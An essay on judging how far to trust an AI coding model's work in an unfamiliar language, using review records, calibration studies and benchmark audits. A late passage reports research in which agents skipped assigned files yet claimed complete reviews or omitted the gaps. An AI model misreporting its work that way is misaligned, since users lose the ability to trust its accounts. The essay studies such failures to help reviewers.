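# How to judge a language model's reliability in a field you do not know by reviewing its work in one you do

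## The problem: how much to expect from a model in an unfamiliar language

A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes text on request, including computer code. Software developers now give these models whole pieces of work, then read, test and correct the results. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. It becomes difficult when someone wants work in a field they do not know, such as a program in a language they cannot read well. They still have to decide how far to rely on the result, but nearly everything they know about the model comes from its work in other fields.

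Suppose a developer who is fluent in Python has reviewed all 40 pieces of Python code that a model wrote for them and found a defect in 4. They now need a server program in Go, a programming language they can barely read. How often should they expect the model's Go code to be wrong?

Python is the developer's baseline domain, the field they know well enough to judge the model's work. Go is the target domain, the unfamiliar field in which they want to rely on it. A change is a unit of work that the user accepts or rejects as a whole, such as a function or a pull request (a bundle of edits submitted for approval). The failure rate is the share of changes that contain at least one defect that matters to the user, and reliability is one minus that share. A change with five such defects counts as one failure, and an ugly variable name in a script that will run once probably doesn't count. In Python,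 the developer has seen a failure rate of 4 in 40, or 10 percent, assuming their reviews caught everything.

Review time is how long a user spends reading, testing and repairing a change before accepting it. Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. If the developer feels 90 percent sure of each Python change and about nine in ten are sound, they are well calibrated. They may feel just as sure of the Go changes, but they have no count of how many were sound to check that confidence against.

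### Expecting too much and expecting too little

Suppose the developer applies the Python figure to Go and reviews the new service, which stores customer orders in a database, as lightly as they now review Python. In Python, a failed database write normally raises an exception, which halts the request unless other code handles it. In Go, a function that can fail usually returns an error value alongside its result, and a program that ignores this value still compiles and keeps running. The model's code ignores the error value from a write, but the line looks normal to a Python reader, and the tests pass because the test database never fails. Weeks later, the real database is overloaded and some writes fail. The service still confirms those orders, so customers pay for goods that nobody ships. The developer then has to find the fault in a language they cannot read, and the missing orders cannot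 be recovered.

Plausible code with a hidden defect does more harm than code that crashes on the first day, because it survives long enough to become the user's problem. This is a central point of tomassetti.me's *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, an essay by a specialist in programming-language tools. Security flaws are a common example, because a program that has one usually still runs well. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reported that Veracode, a company that sells security testing, tracked more than 100 models for a year and put the share of generated code that passed its security checks at 56 percent. Veracode has a commercial interest in the problem, and the pass rate on its checks does not measure how often code fails in real projects. Still, a user who checked only whether the program ran would not have known that the pass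 rate was so low.

Now suppose the developer makes the opposite mistake and assumes that nothing the model writes in Go is any good. The first change is routine and correct. It reads rows from a table and returns them in a standard format. The developer looks up every construct in it and spends several days on a change that needed an hour. They could easily damage the code too, by removing some of its error checks. Good Go code checks for an error after almost every call, which looks like clutter to someone used to Python. By the time the developer reaches the service's payment code, they are tired and behind schedule, so they skim it.

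Low expectations also go out of date. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, describes sessions between the company's engineers and its coding tool, Claude Code. On the most open-ended tasks, 76 percent of sessions succeeded in May 2026 without the engineer having to correct anything, up 50 percentage points in six months. One of Anthropic's own Claude models judged the sessions, and the users were Anthropic staff, so the success rate may not hold elsewhere. But if the trend is even roughly right, a developer who hasn't revised their opinion of these tools in a year probably expects too little.

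### Why not read everything with equal care

Reading every line closely would remove the need for an estimate, at least in Python, but the volume of code now makes this hard to sustain. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of all new code at the company, with engineers approving it, up from 50 percent the previous fall. Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*).

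These are companies describing their own products. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing never defines a "contribution", and that Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Elsewhere, the share depends heavily on who counts and what they count. Sonar sells code-checking tools, and developers who answered its *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* put the share at 65 percent of the code they commit. NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers’ Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds* makes clear that this includes code which AI only "significantly assists with". By far the lowest of these figures, and also the oldest, comes from a study in the journal *Science* that Fortune (2026) described in January. It looked at Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub and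 found that AI had written about 29 percent of those from the United States.

People do not read forty-five times faster than they used to. Lines of code overstate useful output, as Anthropic says of its own earlier figures, but the company also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck across 718 firms, where reviews took longer after the firms adopted coding agents.

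Reviewers seem to read AI-written code less closely, so a team can truthfully say it reviews everything even when most of its reviewers read only for the gist. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 people in the United States and Europe, and Inc. Russia reported the results. About 82 percent said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand. Yet 58 percent said that people grasp only the general intent of the code, and another 11 percent said that people mainly check whether it runs and passes its automatic tests.

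The developer with one Go service to build is in a smaller version of the same position. A request of twenty lines can bring back five thousand lines of code, which take little effort to generate but far more to read. tomassetti.me calls this the "review cliff". Someone who has to look up the syntax as they go will reach it much sooner, so they will read only some of the code closely. Developers at a large software company seem to have reached the same view. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses, they counted saving reviewers' attention for the most important concerns among their most useful strategies. Using AI to review code was not associated with less trouble keeping up.

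### What people rely on when they have not read the code

Developers already depend on a lot of code they have never read. An engineer at Mechanical Orchard, which modernises old mainframe software, asks in a company post where this trust comes from.

Engineers at that company trust their colleagues' code because the company hires only people whose code the others would want to trust, and because the engineers write code in pairs, or at least review it, and test it. A model whose output nobody reads has passed none of these checks. An interview cannot replace the hiring process, because interviews are designed for humans and the model keeps changing. Nobody has worked beside the model, and if it also wrote the tests, they may repeat its mistakes. Reviewing its code restores some of the shared work, and the 40 Python changes are a modest amount of it. Even a lot of shared work may not lead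 to trust. The engineer had spent a lot of time pairing with Claude as if it were a colleague and still would not leave it without close supervision.

A post from Mechanical Orchard suggests that people trust compilers, the programs that translate a developer's code into instructions for the machine, because they have done the right thing a great many times and have not done anything bad for years. According to the post, determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, is probably not the reason, since people also trust some JavaScript engines in web browsers that optimise code as it runs and can produce different machine instructions each time. Compilers did not always have this record. An essay on tomassetti.me describes developers wondering whether a fault lay in their own code or in the compiler. It was nearly always in their own code, but a Microsoft compiler did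 mishandle variables declared in loops.

The same essay does argue that determinism matters. When a deterministic code generator makes a mistake, someone can fix the generator, and everything it produces afterwards is better. I think this argument holds despite the first post's objection.

Past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour only if the same system is still producing the output. Compilers come with version numbers and changelogs. Mechanical Orchard's engineer complains that a model, as a hosted service, has no changelog, but grants that the changes so far have mostly been improvements.

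Developers trust libraries, the packages of ready-made code they download, because other people use them. The programmer Yegge says he has never looked at the 225,000 lines of Go in his tool Beads, which tens of thousands of people use every day. Because of those users, the engineer at Mechanical Orchard would trust Beads about as much as most other open-source projects. The engineer would trust code that a model had produced for one person significantly less, since that person is the first to run it.

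Fresh output from a model has none of these grounds in full. The model itself has plenty of users and something of a track record, but a change it wrote this morning has neither. The developer can build up a record of the model's work, change by change, and then ask how well it predicts the quality of the next one. Kate Spinney, another engineer at the company, proposed a standard for such a record, which her colleague calls the Kate Test. She would be happy to stop looking at a model's code once she had spent five hours going through a body of it without wanting to rip anything out or change it massively. The developer could readily run this test in Python, but it would not mean much in Go, because someone who barely reads the language may find nothing to rip out in five hours of bad code.

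### The model as an opaque service

Other developers think this is the wrong standard. Garrett, in *The trust problem that you already solved*, compares the model to another team in the same company. Developers use the payments team's service without auditing its code. They read the documentation, call the service, and stop worrying after it has returned the right answer a hundred times. Garrett recommends treating the model the same way and mapping its "reliability frontier", the boundary between the kinds of task it handles dependably and the kinds whose output still needs a close reading. Garrett places routine database endpoints and data transformation inside the frontier, but would read every character of a custom encryption scheme, which falls outside it.

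In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes drifting into the same practice, but he is less comfortable with it. He no longer reviews every line that coding agents write for him, even in software that other people will depend on. He thinks of the agents as he once thought of a team that handed him an image-resizing service, but Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose and cannot answer for its mistakes. He also worries about the normalization of deviance, in which people come to see a skipped precaution as safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Every correct change that he did not check makes him more likely to trust the model at the wrong moment.

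Much of this view seems right. Trust should depend on the kind of task, and close reading was never the only way to check software. Willison (2026) writes that reading every line was never even the most effective way. But the comparison with a service is weaker than it looks, because every call to the payments service runs the same code, which other teams also use, while each change from a model is new code. Willison partly concedes this when he says that he now values evidence that somebody has used a piece of software more than the quality of its tests and documentation.

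Garrett drew the map by watching the model produce correct work, so the developer in the example can draw one only for a language in which they can recognise correct work. They can do this for Python, but for Go they can check little more than whether the service runs and whether its answers look sensible. Garrett's rule is to read every character when there is no evidence that the model does that kind of task correctly, and this developer cannot read Go well enough to do so.

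## Why a model cannot be interviewed like a colleague

A developer who cannot judge Go code might try to judge its author instead. A manager who has never written Go can hire a Go programmer after an interview, a look at a CV and a call to a former employer. The developer could likewise ask the model how good its Go is or set it a few problems. The engineer at Mechanical Orchard doubts that this would work, writing that "we kinda can't" interview a model. Interviews work, when they do, because of certain facts about people, few of which hold for a model.

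### What an interview relies on

An interviewer sees a small sample of what a candidate can do and can reasonably guess the rest, because people's skills tend to go together. Someone who can explain why two parts of a program should not write to the same data at once can almost certainly write a loop. Candidates also know roughly what they can do, and they have some reason to be honest about it, since they will have to do the job. The interviewer can ask their former employers about them, and the person interviewed is the same person who will do the work.

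Even with all this, interviews are a fairly weak way to judge people. Research on hiring has generally found that unstructured conversations predict job performance poorly. Employers do better when they ask every candidate the same job-related questions or set a work sample (a small piece of the real job), but these methods still misjudge many people.

A model can produce a work sample of twenty trial functions in a few minutes, but somebody has to mark it. When a company sets a candidate an exercise in Go, somebody who knows Go marks it. The developer could mark only a Python exercise, and the 40 changes they have already reviewed amount to one. To judge the model's Go from those changes, they need to know whether skill in one language goes together with skill in another.

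Models and people seem to differ somewhat in which problems are hard for them. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) gave several fairly small models about 4,000 problems from a secondary-school mathematics competition, whose results show how hard each problem is for people. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical predictor, to estimate a model's chance of success from its internal activity just before it began to answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the predicted difficulty had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with human difficulty (1 would mean exactly the same order) when the model did little reasoning. With a lot of reasoning, the correlation fell to about 0.45, although the model solved more of the problems. An interviewer who moves from easy questions to hard ones is using a human scale of difficulty, and on this evidence that scale fits a model less well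 as the model gets better. The evidence comes from school mathematics, so it may not carry over to database code.

Interviewers also ask candidates how they work, and usually believe the answer. Mechanical Orchard's engineers practise test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test first and then only enough code to pass it. According to the company's post, models do not work this way even when their output describes the work as test-driven. When an engineer supplies good tests and asks for the minimum code that passes them, a model sometimes adds features that the tests do not require.

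### Two ways for a self-assessment to be wrong

A model will put a number on its chances of success, and researchers can compare such numbers with what happens. The simplest error is overconfidence, the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. Suppose the developer had asked the model before each of the 40 Python changes how likely the change was to be sound, and it had answered 98 percent every time. In fact 36 of the 40, or 90 percent, were sound, so the model was overconfident by 8 percentage points. Subtracting 8 points from every future answer would make the answers well calibrated, but they still wouldn't help the developer decide which changes to read closely, because they would all be the same.

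For that, the model has to give sound changes higher numbers than defective ones, an ability statisticians call discrimination. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, there are 36 × 4 = 144 pairs of one sound change and one defective change. If the sound change had the higher number in 108 of these pairs, the AUROC would be 0.75. If every change got 98 percent, every pair would be a tie, and because ties count as half, the AUROC would be 0.5.

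A good AUROC can overstate a model's self-knowledge. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that a figure pooled across many tasks mixes self-knowledge with task difficulty, so a model can score well just by giving higher numbers to easy tasks. To find out whether it can tell its good attempts from its bad ones, researchers have to compare several attempts at the same task. Spotting hard tasks is useful too, but the developer can partly do that without asking the model.

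### Predictions before the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) came closest to giving models a job interview in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection. For each task, they asked the model to estimate its chance of succeeding in a single attempt, without solving the task yet, and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate session.

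Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Only the Claude family improved with general ability. Its overconfidence fell and its AUROC appeared to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off extended reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its prediction.

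A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure, as a junior colleague would. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, and the model could accept or decline each one with the earlier contracts and their outcomes in view. A contract paid $1 for a correct solution to a BigCodeBench task and charged $1 for a wrong one. The tasks came from two pools, one of 271 tasks that all the models tested at the time had solved and one of 193 that they had all failed. The researchers built one sequence for every possible order of the two kinds, 2⁹ = 512 in all, so half of the contracts were winnable. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

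By the ninth contract, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50 percent. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. Turning down more contracts would not have helped if its predictions had been pure guesswork, so it must have been giving winnable tasks somewhat higher predicted chances from the start. It then began to require a higher predicted chance before accepting a contract.

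This is some evidence that the stated numbers are meaningful. Across all the models, the decisions were roughly those of a rational, somewhat cautious contractor who believed the predictions, although the predictions were too high.

The third experiment used longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. Ten models worked on 499 of them, with up to 70 tool calls per task (a tool call is a command or script that the model runs), and gave a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, though Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. These models quickly became confident about tasks they went on to solve, and more slowly became confident about tasks they went on to fail, so their discrimination rose early and then fell below its starting level.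 Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after the work than at the first step. The models that used extended reasoning did no better than the rest, which makes it less likely that switching off reasoning explains the earlier results.

Barkan and colleagues did not test human programmers, so their results do not show that a human colleague would have done better. People's knowledge of their own abilities is easy to overestimate. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), one human tester and a range of models answered 200 questions and stated their confidence. The score was the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so 0 is perfect and always stating 50 percent confidence gets 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and the human 0.105. One tester is limited evidence, but the result suggests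 that the best models of early 2026 were about as good as a person at judging whether their answers to individual questions were right.

A person can rehearse a task in their head before answering, but it is less clear what a model can do. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) point out in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* that a model cannot run itself and look at the result, so it has to estimate its own behaviour. They asked models to sort exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves, based on whether they would answer correctly and how much text they would need. The larger models of 2025 ordered about 70 percent of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When models predicted which words they would list as associations for a given word, the best was right 63 percent of the time.

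### Judgements on finished work

In practice, the developer is more likely to ask afterwards whether the code is right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Solutions in SWE-bench Pro change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks. A separate session of the same model, with read-only access to the project, estimated the chance of success before any work, partway through, and after reading the finished patch (the set of edits). One version of the final review prompt told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

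| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

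The ordinary review after the work was the least informative for two of the three models, and barely better than guessing for Gemini. These AUROC figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes. The 95 percent interval for GPT-5.2-Codex after reading the patch is 0.46 to 0.70, which includes chance. Still, all three models separated successes from failures better before the work than in an ordinary review of the result, although the reviewer had more information.

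Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a finished patch is persuasive because it looks plausible. In one task, on the web browser qutebrowser, the model put the chance of success at 45 percent before the work began. The main risk it listed was that it lacked the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath. After reading a tidy patch, it put the chance at 82 percent, but the patch failed. A Python developer reading Go is also prone to trusting a patch because it looks plausible.

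The models often gave failed work a high chance of success. Across all the models and methods, 62 percent of the predictions for tasks that failed were 70 percent or higher. The opposite mistake was less common, with 11 percent of the predictions for successful tasks below 30 percent. Estimates made during the work fell over time in 97 percent of the Claude runs and 71 percent of the GPT runs, but they fell about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed.

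Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped and was still cheap, raising the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For example, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix to the book catalogue Open Library an 85 percent chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave the new field out of the output, and gave it 25 percent. The patch failed. The gain varied by model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates by about 11 points for good patches and 12 points for bad ones, so the model became less overconfident but no better at telling them apart. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones, though with so few tasks the difference could be chance.

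Consulting several models is no safeguard if they all make the same mistake. In 87 percent of cases, the three models agreed before the work on whether a task would succeed, but their shared prediction was right in only 13 percent of those cases. When prompted to look for bugs, they agreed on 44 percent of the tasks and were right in 38 percent of those. A second model's approval should therefore add little to the developer's confidence, unless the developer has seen the two models disagree usefully before.

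### Confidence in less familiar languages

The developer wants to know about Go, but the tasks in BigCodeBench are all in Python. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) is more relevant because it includes Go. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves most. Six models, including GPT-4o and the small Mistral 7B, answered mostly multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. To measure absolute confidence, the researchers had the model give a score between 0 and 1 with each answer. To measure relative confidence, they had it pick which of two questions it was surer about, then turned many such choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

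Absolute confidence exceeded actual performance most in languages where the models did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript the two were closer, and models were sometimes underconfident. This could happen simply because a model gives much the same confidence whatever the language, which would make its overconfidence largest where it is right least often. The developer therefore can't tell from the model's tone when it has moved from a language it handles well to one it doesn't. Go is a common language, so the effect there is presumably milder than in COBOL.

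The paper's statistics are much less convincing than this basic pattern. Its main correlation, 0.775, relates actual performance to absolute confidence minus relative confidence. That difference is not overconfidence, because the relative scores come from comparing questions with one another and were then stretched onto a scale from 0 to 1, so they do not show how often the model expects to be right. The correlation is also positive, so the difference grows as performance improves. In one passage, the researchers take this to mean that stronger models and better-known languages show more overestimation, but in the abstract they claim the reverse.

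The table that reports these correlations has another problem, which is that it gives identical figures for the 37 languages and the six models. The figures fit the languages. Across only six models, luck alone would produce a rank correlation at least as strong as 0.775 about 7 times in 100 (a p-value of about 0.07), but the table gives a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. The row for the models is probably a copying error. A smaller test on written code, in eight languages, used the same doubtful difference, so it does not settle the matter. The charts of confidence against performance are the part worth relying on, but even they mostly concern multiple-choice questions, in which a model picks from given answers rather than writing a working service.

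### Newer models, and a moving target

None of the models in these three studies came out after early 2026, and results for later models are more mixed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports some of these results in a side study on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program given only the compiled version and its documentation. Hidden tests score the rebuilt program out of 100, and the model estimates that score without seeing it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, also overrated itself, and gave scores in the mid-90s to several runs that earned less than 50.

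Claude Opus 5, however, mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. It gave 86 to two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. This is relevant to the Mechanical Orchard engineer's complaint that a model keeps changing under its users. A developer used to taking 20 points off Opus 4.8's estimates would have made most of Opus 5's less accurate by doing the same. The researchers had also changed how they asked the question between the two rounds, so the new model may not be the whole explanation. Opus 5 also overestimated its score on one very large program, the source code of the PHP language, where it and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated around 70 and the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

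The same researchers asked another standard interview question, how long a job would take. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both answered roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, however long the tasks really took. Opus 4.8's runs happened to last about that long, so a developer who checked only its averages, 99 minutes forecast and 85 actual, would have wrongly concluded that it could estimate how long a task would take. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and needed 17.5.

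A model's reports of what it has already done should be easier to get right than its forecasts, because it can consult the record of the session. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with logs of which files they had opened. In 67.9 percent of runs, the model did not read every file it had been asked to read. In 80.4 percent of those runs, or a little over half of all runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. The models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of models that read everything. If the developer asks for a review of the Go service and gets back a clean report, they should check which files the model opened before relying on it.

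The best results come from mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AutoformBench* (2026) compared models' final reports on Lean tasks with an independent check and found that 2,959 of 2,969 were correct. The other ten falsely claimed success. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The reports were probably this accurate because a model can run the Lean checker itself and report the result, which leaves it little to estimate.

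Programming in Go falls between the two. The compiler and the tests give clear results, so a model's report that the code compiles and passes its tests is probably right, and the developer can check by running both again. But neither detects the ignored database error, so whether the model calls the service reliable depends on the kind of judgement that Kaddour and colleagues found to be poor.

### Correcting the numbers

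A model's self-assessments are still of some use. Most models are a little better than chance at telling their successes from their failures, and their overconfidence is regular enough to correct. One standard correction, Platt scaling, uses past predictions and outcomes to fit a curve that turns a stated confidence into a realistic one. Kaddour and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished patches. They measured calibration error by grouping predictions of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. Platt scaling cut this error from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas asking the model to look for bugs had cut it only to 0.30.

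The correction leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the model's confidence has so little to do with its success, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and almost every corrected prediction must be close to 35 percent, the model's overall success rate. The developer could have found that rate by counting successes, without asking the model for predictions.

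The correction also needs outcomes, and the developer has 40 in Python but none in Go. If the model also puts the chance at 98 percent for every Go change, subtracting the 8 points learned in Python gives 90 percent, however many of the Go changes are defective. Some evidence suggests that improvements in calibration do not transfer well to other kinds of task. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) tested GPT-5.5's predictions about which command-line tasks it could do, before and after changes to the software that runs the model. Calibration improved on new tasks from the same families. On 46 tasks of independent kinds, the calibration error fell from 0.192 to 0.143, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement.

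A model's internal activity may be a better signal than what it writes. Probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on this activity reached an AUROC above 0.7 for several models before the model began its answer. The signal weakened as the models improved. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, moving from low to high reasoning raised the success rate from 86.6 to 92.0 percent but lowered the simplest probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, though a more complex probe recovered most of the loss. Users of a hosted model cannot see its internal activity anyway.

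### Benchmark scores as a CV

If the candidate's own account is weak, an employer can turn to the CV. For a model, the nearest equivalent is its scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. Higher scores are good evidence that a model is broadly more capable than another, but not that it assesses itself better. In the comparison by Ezra and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest general ability but averaged 50 percent, the level of guessing, when predicting its own behaviour.

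Benchmark scores are the closest thing a model has to a CV, and they can be unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 82 of these (59.4 percent), or about a sixth of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. Training on the problems makes a score too high and faulty tests make it too low, and a reader cannot tell how far the two errors cancel out.

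Faulty marking also matters for the studies of self-prediction, because they count a rejected patch as a failure. Some of the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified may have been correct confidence in correct work. The same would be true of the results from Kaddour and colleagues if SWE-bench Pro had similar faults. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 tasks and predicted 73, so 38 of its 65 rejected patches would have to be correct for the overconfidence to disappear. The figure would be 34 of 73 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55 of 78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Many patches marked by a faulty test will be wrong anyway, so bad marking could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The contract experiment, which used neither benchmark, also found overconfidence.

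Even a clean benchmark averages results over tasks that other people chose and marked by their own standards. SWE-bench Verified, for example, draws all its problems from Python projects. An employer with doubts about a CV can call someone who has worked with the applicant on similar jobs. The developer has no such reference for Go. For Python, the reference is their own review of the model's work on 40 tasks, which they chose and judged by what mattered to them.

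## What a review costs and what the cost reveals

The time those 40 reviews took is also evidence about the model. The developer spent 15 minutes reading and testing each change, or 600 minutes in all. Repairing the four defective changes took another 30 minutes each, or 120 minutes. The total was 720 minutes, an average of 18 minutes per change. The developer estimates that writing such a change by hand would take 45 minutes.

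### Where the minutes go

A review takes time for reading, testing, repair and rework. A user who records the time for each separately learns more than the total would show.

Reading time depends mostly on how much code there is and how clearly the model wrote it. A long reading time is weak evidence of a defect, since correct code can be twice as long as it needs to be. It does show how hard the code will be to follow when someone has to change it.

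Testing means running the code and comparing the results with what the user expected. A change that works at once on the user's own data is decent evidence that the model understood the task. If the user keeps inventing new cases before they feel sure, the extra minutes are probably due more to the stakes than to the model.

Repair is the part most closely tied to the failure rate, because a sound change needs no repair. The number of repairs matters as well as the time they take. In a review of 40 changes, four half-hour repairs take the same total time as one two-hour repair, but the failure rate is 10 percent in the first case and 2.5 percent in the second.

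Some repairs only bring working code up to a project's standards. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives rough figures, based on an old model and a tiny sample. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined 15 pull requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects. None was ready to merge, and METR's staff estimated that making one acceptable would take 42 minutes on average. The projects' own maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves. Even the four pull requests that passed all the original tests needed about 26 minutes each, mostly for missing tests, documentation and formatting. A user with a one-off script could skip most of that work, so it helps to log repairs of real defects separately from tidying.

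Rework is throwing a change away and starting again, either with a new request or by hand. It usually means that the model misunderstood the task or could not do it. Discarded attempts are easy to leave out of a record because they produce no accepted change. If the developer had thrown away five more changes and counted only the 40 they kept, the true failure rate would be 9 in 45, or 20 percent.

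### Tests, benchmarks and other people's reports

The effort a review takes is useful evidence partly because it reflects the user's own tasks and standards. Nobody has to set up an experiment to measure it, because a careful user has to review the work anyway. It is also close to what the user wants to know, which is how much effort it takes to turn the model's output into work they can accept.

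Tests take less work than a review, and a computer can repeat them after every change. They also run code that a tired reader would skim. But they check only what somebody thought to test. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 pull requests from AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. All the solutions in the main comparison had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. The share rejected may well be lower now, because the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and no model could respond to comments as a human contributor would.

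To allow for inconsistent reviewing, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. Competent people working on the same software evidently disagree about what is acceptable, which is a good reason to prefer a record based on one's own standards.

Benchmarks have the weaknesses of their tests, including a tendency to reject good work. OpenAI says this happens because programmers wrote many of the tests to confirm a particular change, so a different but equally correct solution can fail.

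Other people's reports are the least reliable of these sources, at least when they concern time saved. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they ran for METR with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from projects the developers knew well. The developers listed the tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read the study's design predicted time savings of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

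This result also suggests that the developer's memory of review times may be unreliable. The slowdown appeared only when the researchers compared the times that participants had noted after each task. A general feeling that Python reviews go quickly could be wrong in the same way, so the developer should write down the minutes after reviewing each change.

The least reliable number in the running example is the 45 minutes by hand, which is only an estimate. People in the trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about how AI affected those times. The developer could check the estimate by tossing a coin before some tasks, then writing the code by hand and timing the work whenever it lands tails.

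I think the time a review takes deserves the most weight when the work is in Python, if the user logs it. Testing is part of the review because it helps the user decide whether to accept a change. The main weakness of the record is that it contains only the defects the reviewer found, so a quick review can mean that the code was good or that the reviewer read it poorly.

### The Kate Test

Under the Kate Test, Spinney's standard at Mechanical Orchard, a reviewer can stop reading after five hours of finding nothing to remove or massively change. At 15 minutes a change, five hours covers 20 changes, half of the developer's record.

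The Kate Test is good at detecting rework and heavy repair, as judged by the person who will have to work with the code. It also takes long enough that one impressive piece of work won't decide the result. The engineer who wrote about it likes that it is measurable and that a model could plausibly pass. It can also be used to assess checks that take less effort. The engineer has been trying to build a routine in which several models repeatedly read, simplify and improve a piece of code, and hopes that the result will one day pass the test. At the time of writing, the routine did not work well enough.

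However, the size of a correction doesn't reliably show how much the defect matters. Checking for the ignored database error would take only a few lines, so a reviewer could add them in passing and still feel that nothing had needed a massive change, even though the service would have lost customers' orders without them. The developer's own record is hard to score for a similar reason. Half an hour is a long repair for a change that takes 45 minutes to write, but most of that time may have gone on finding one wrong line.

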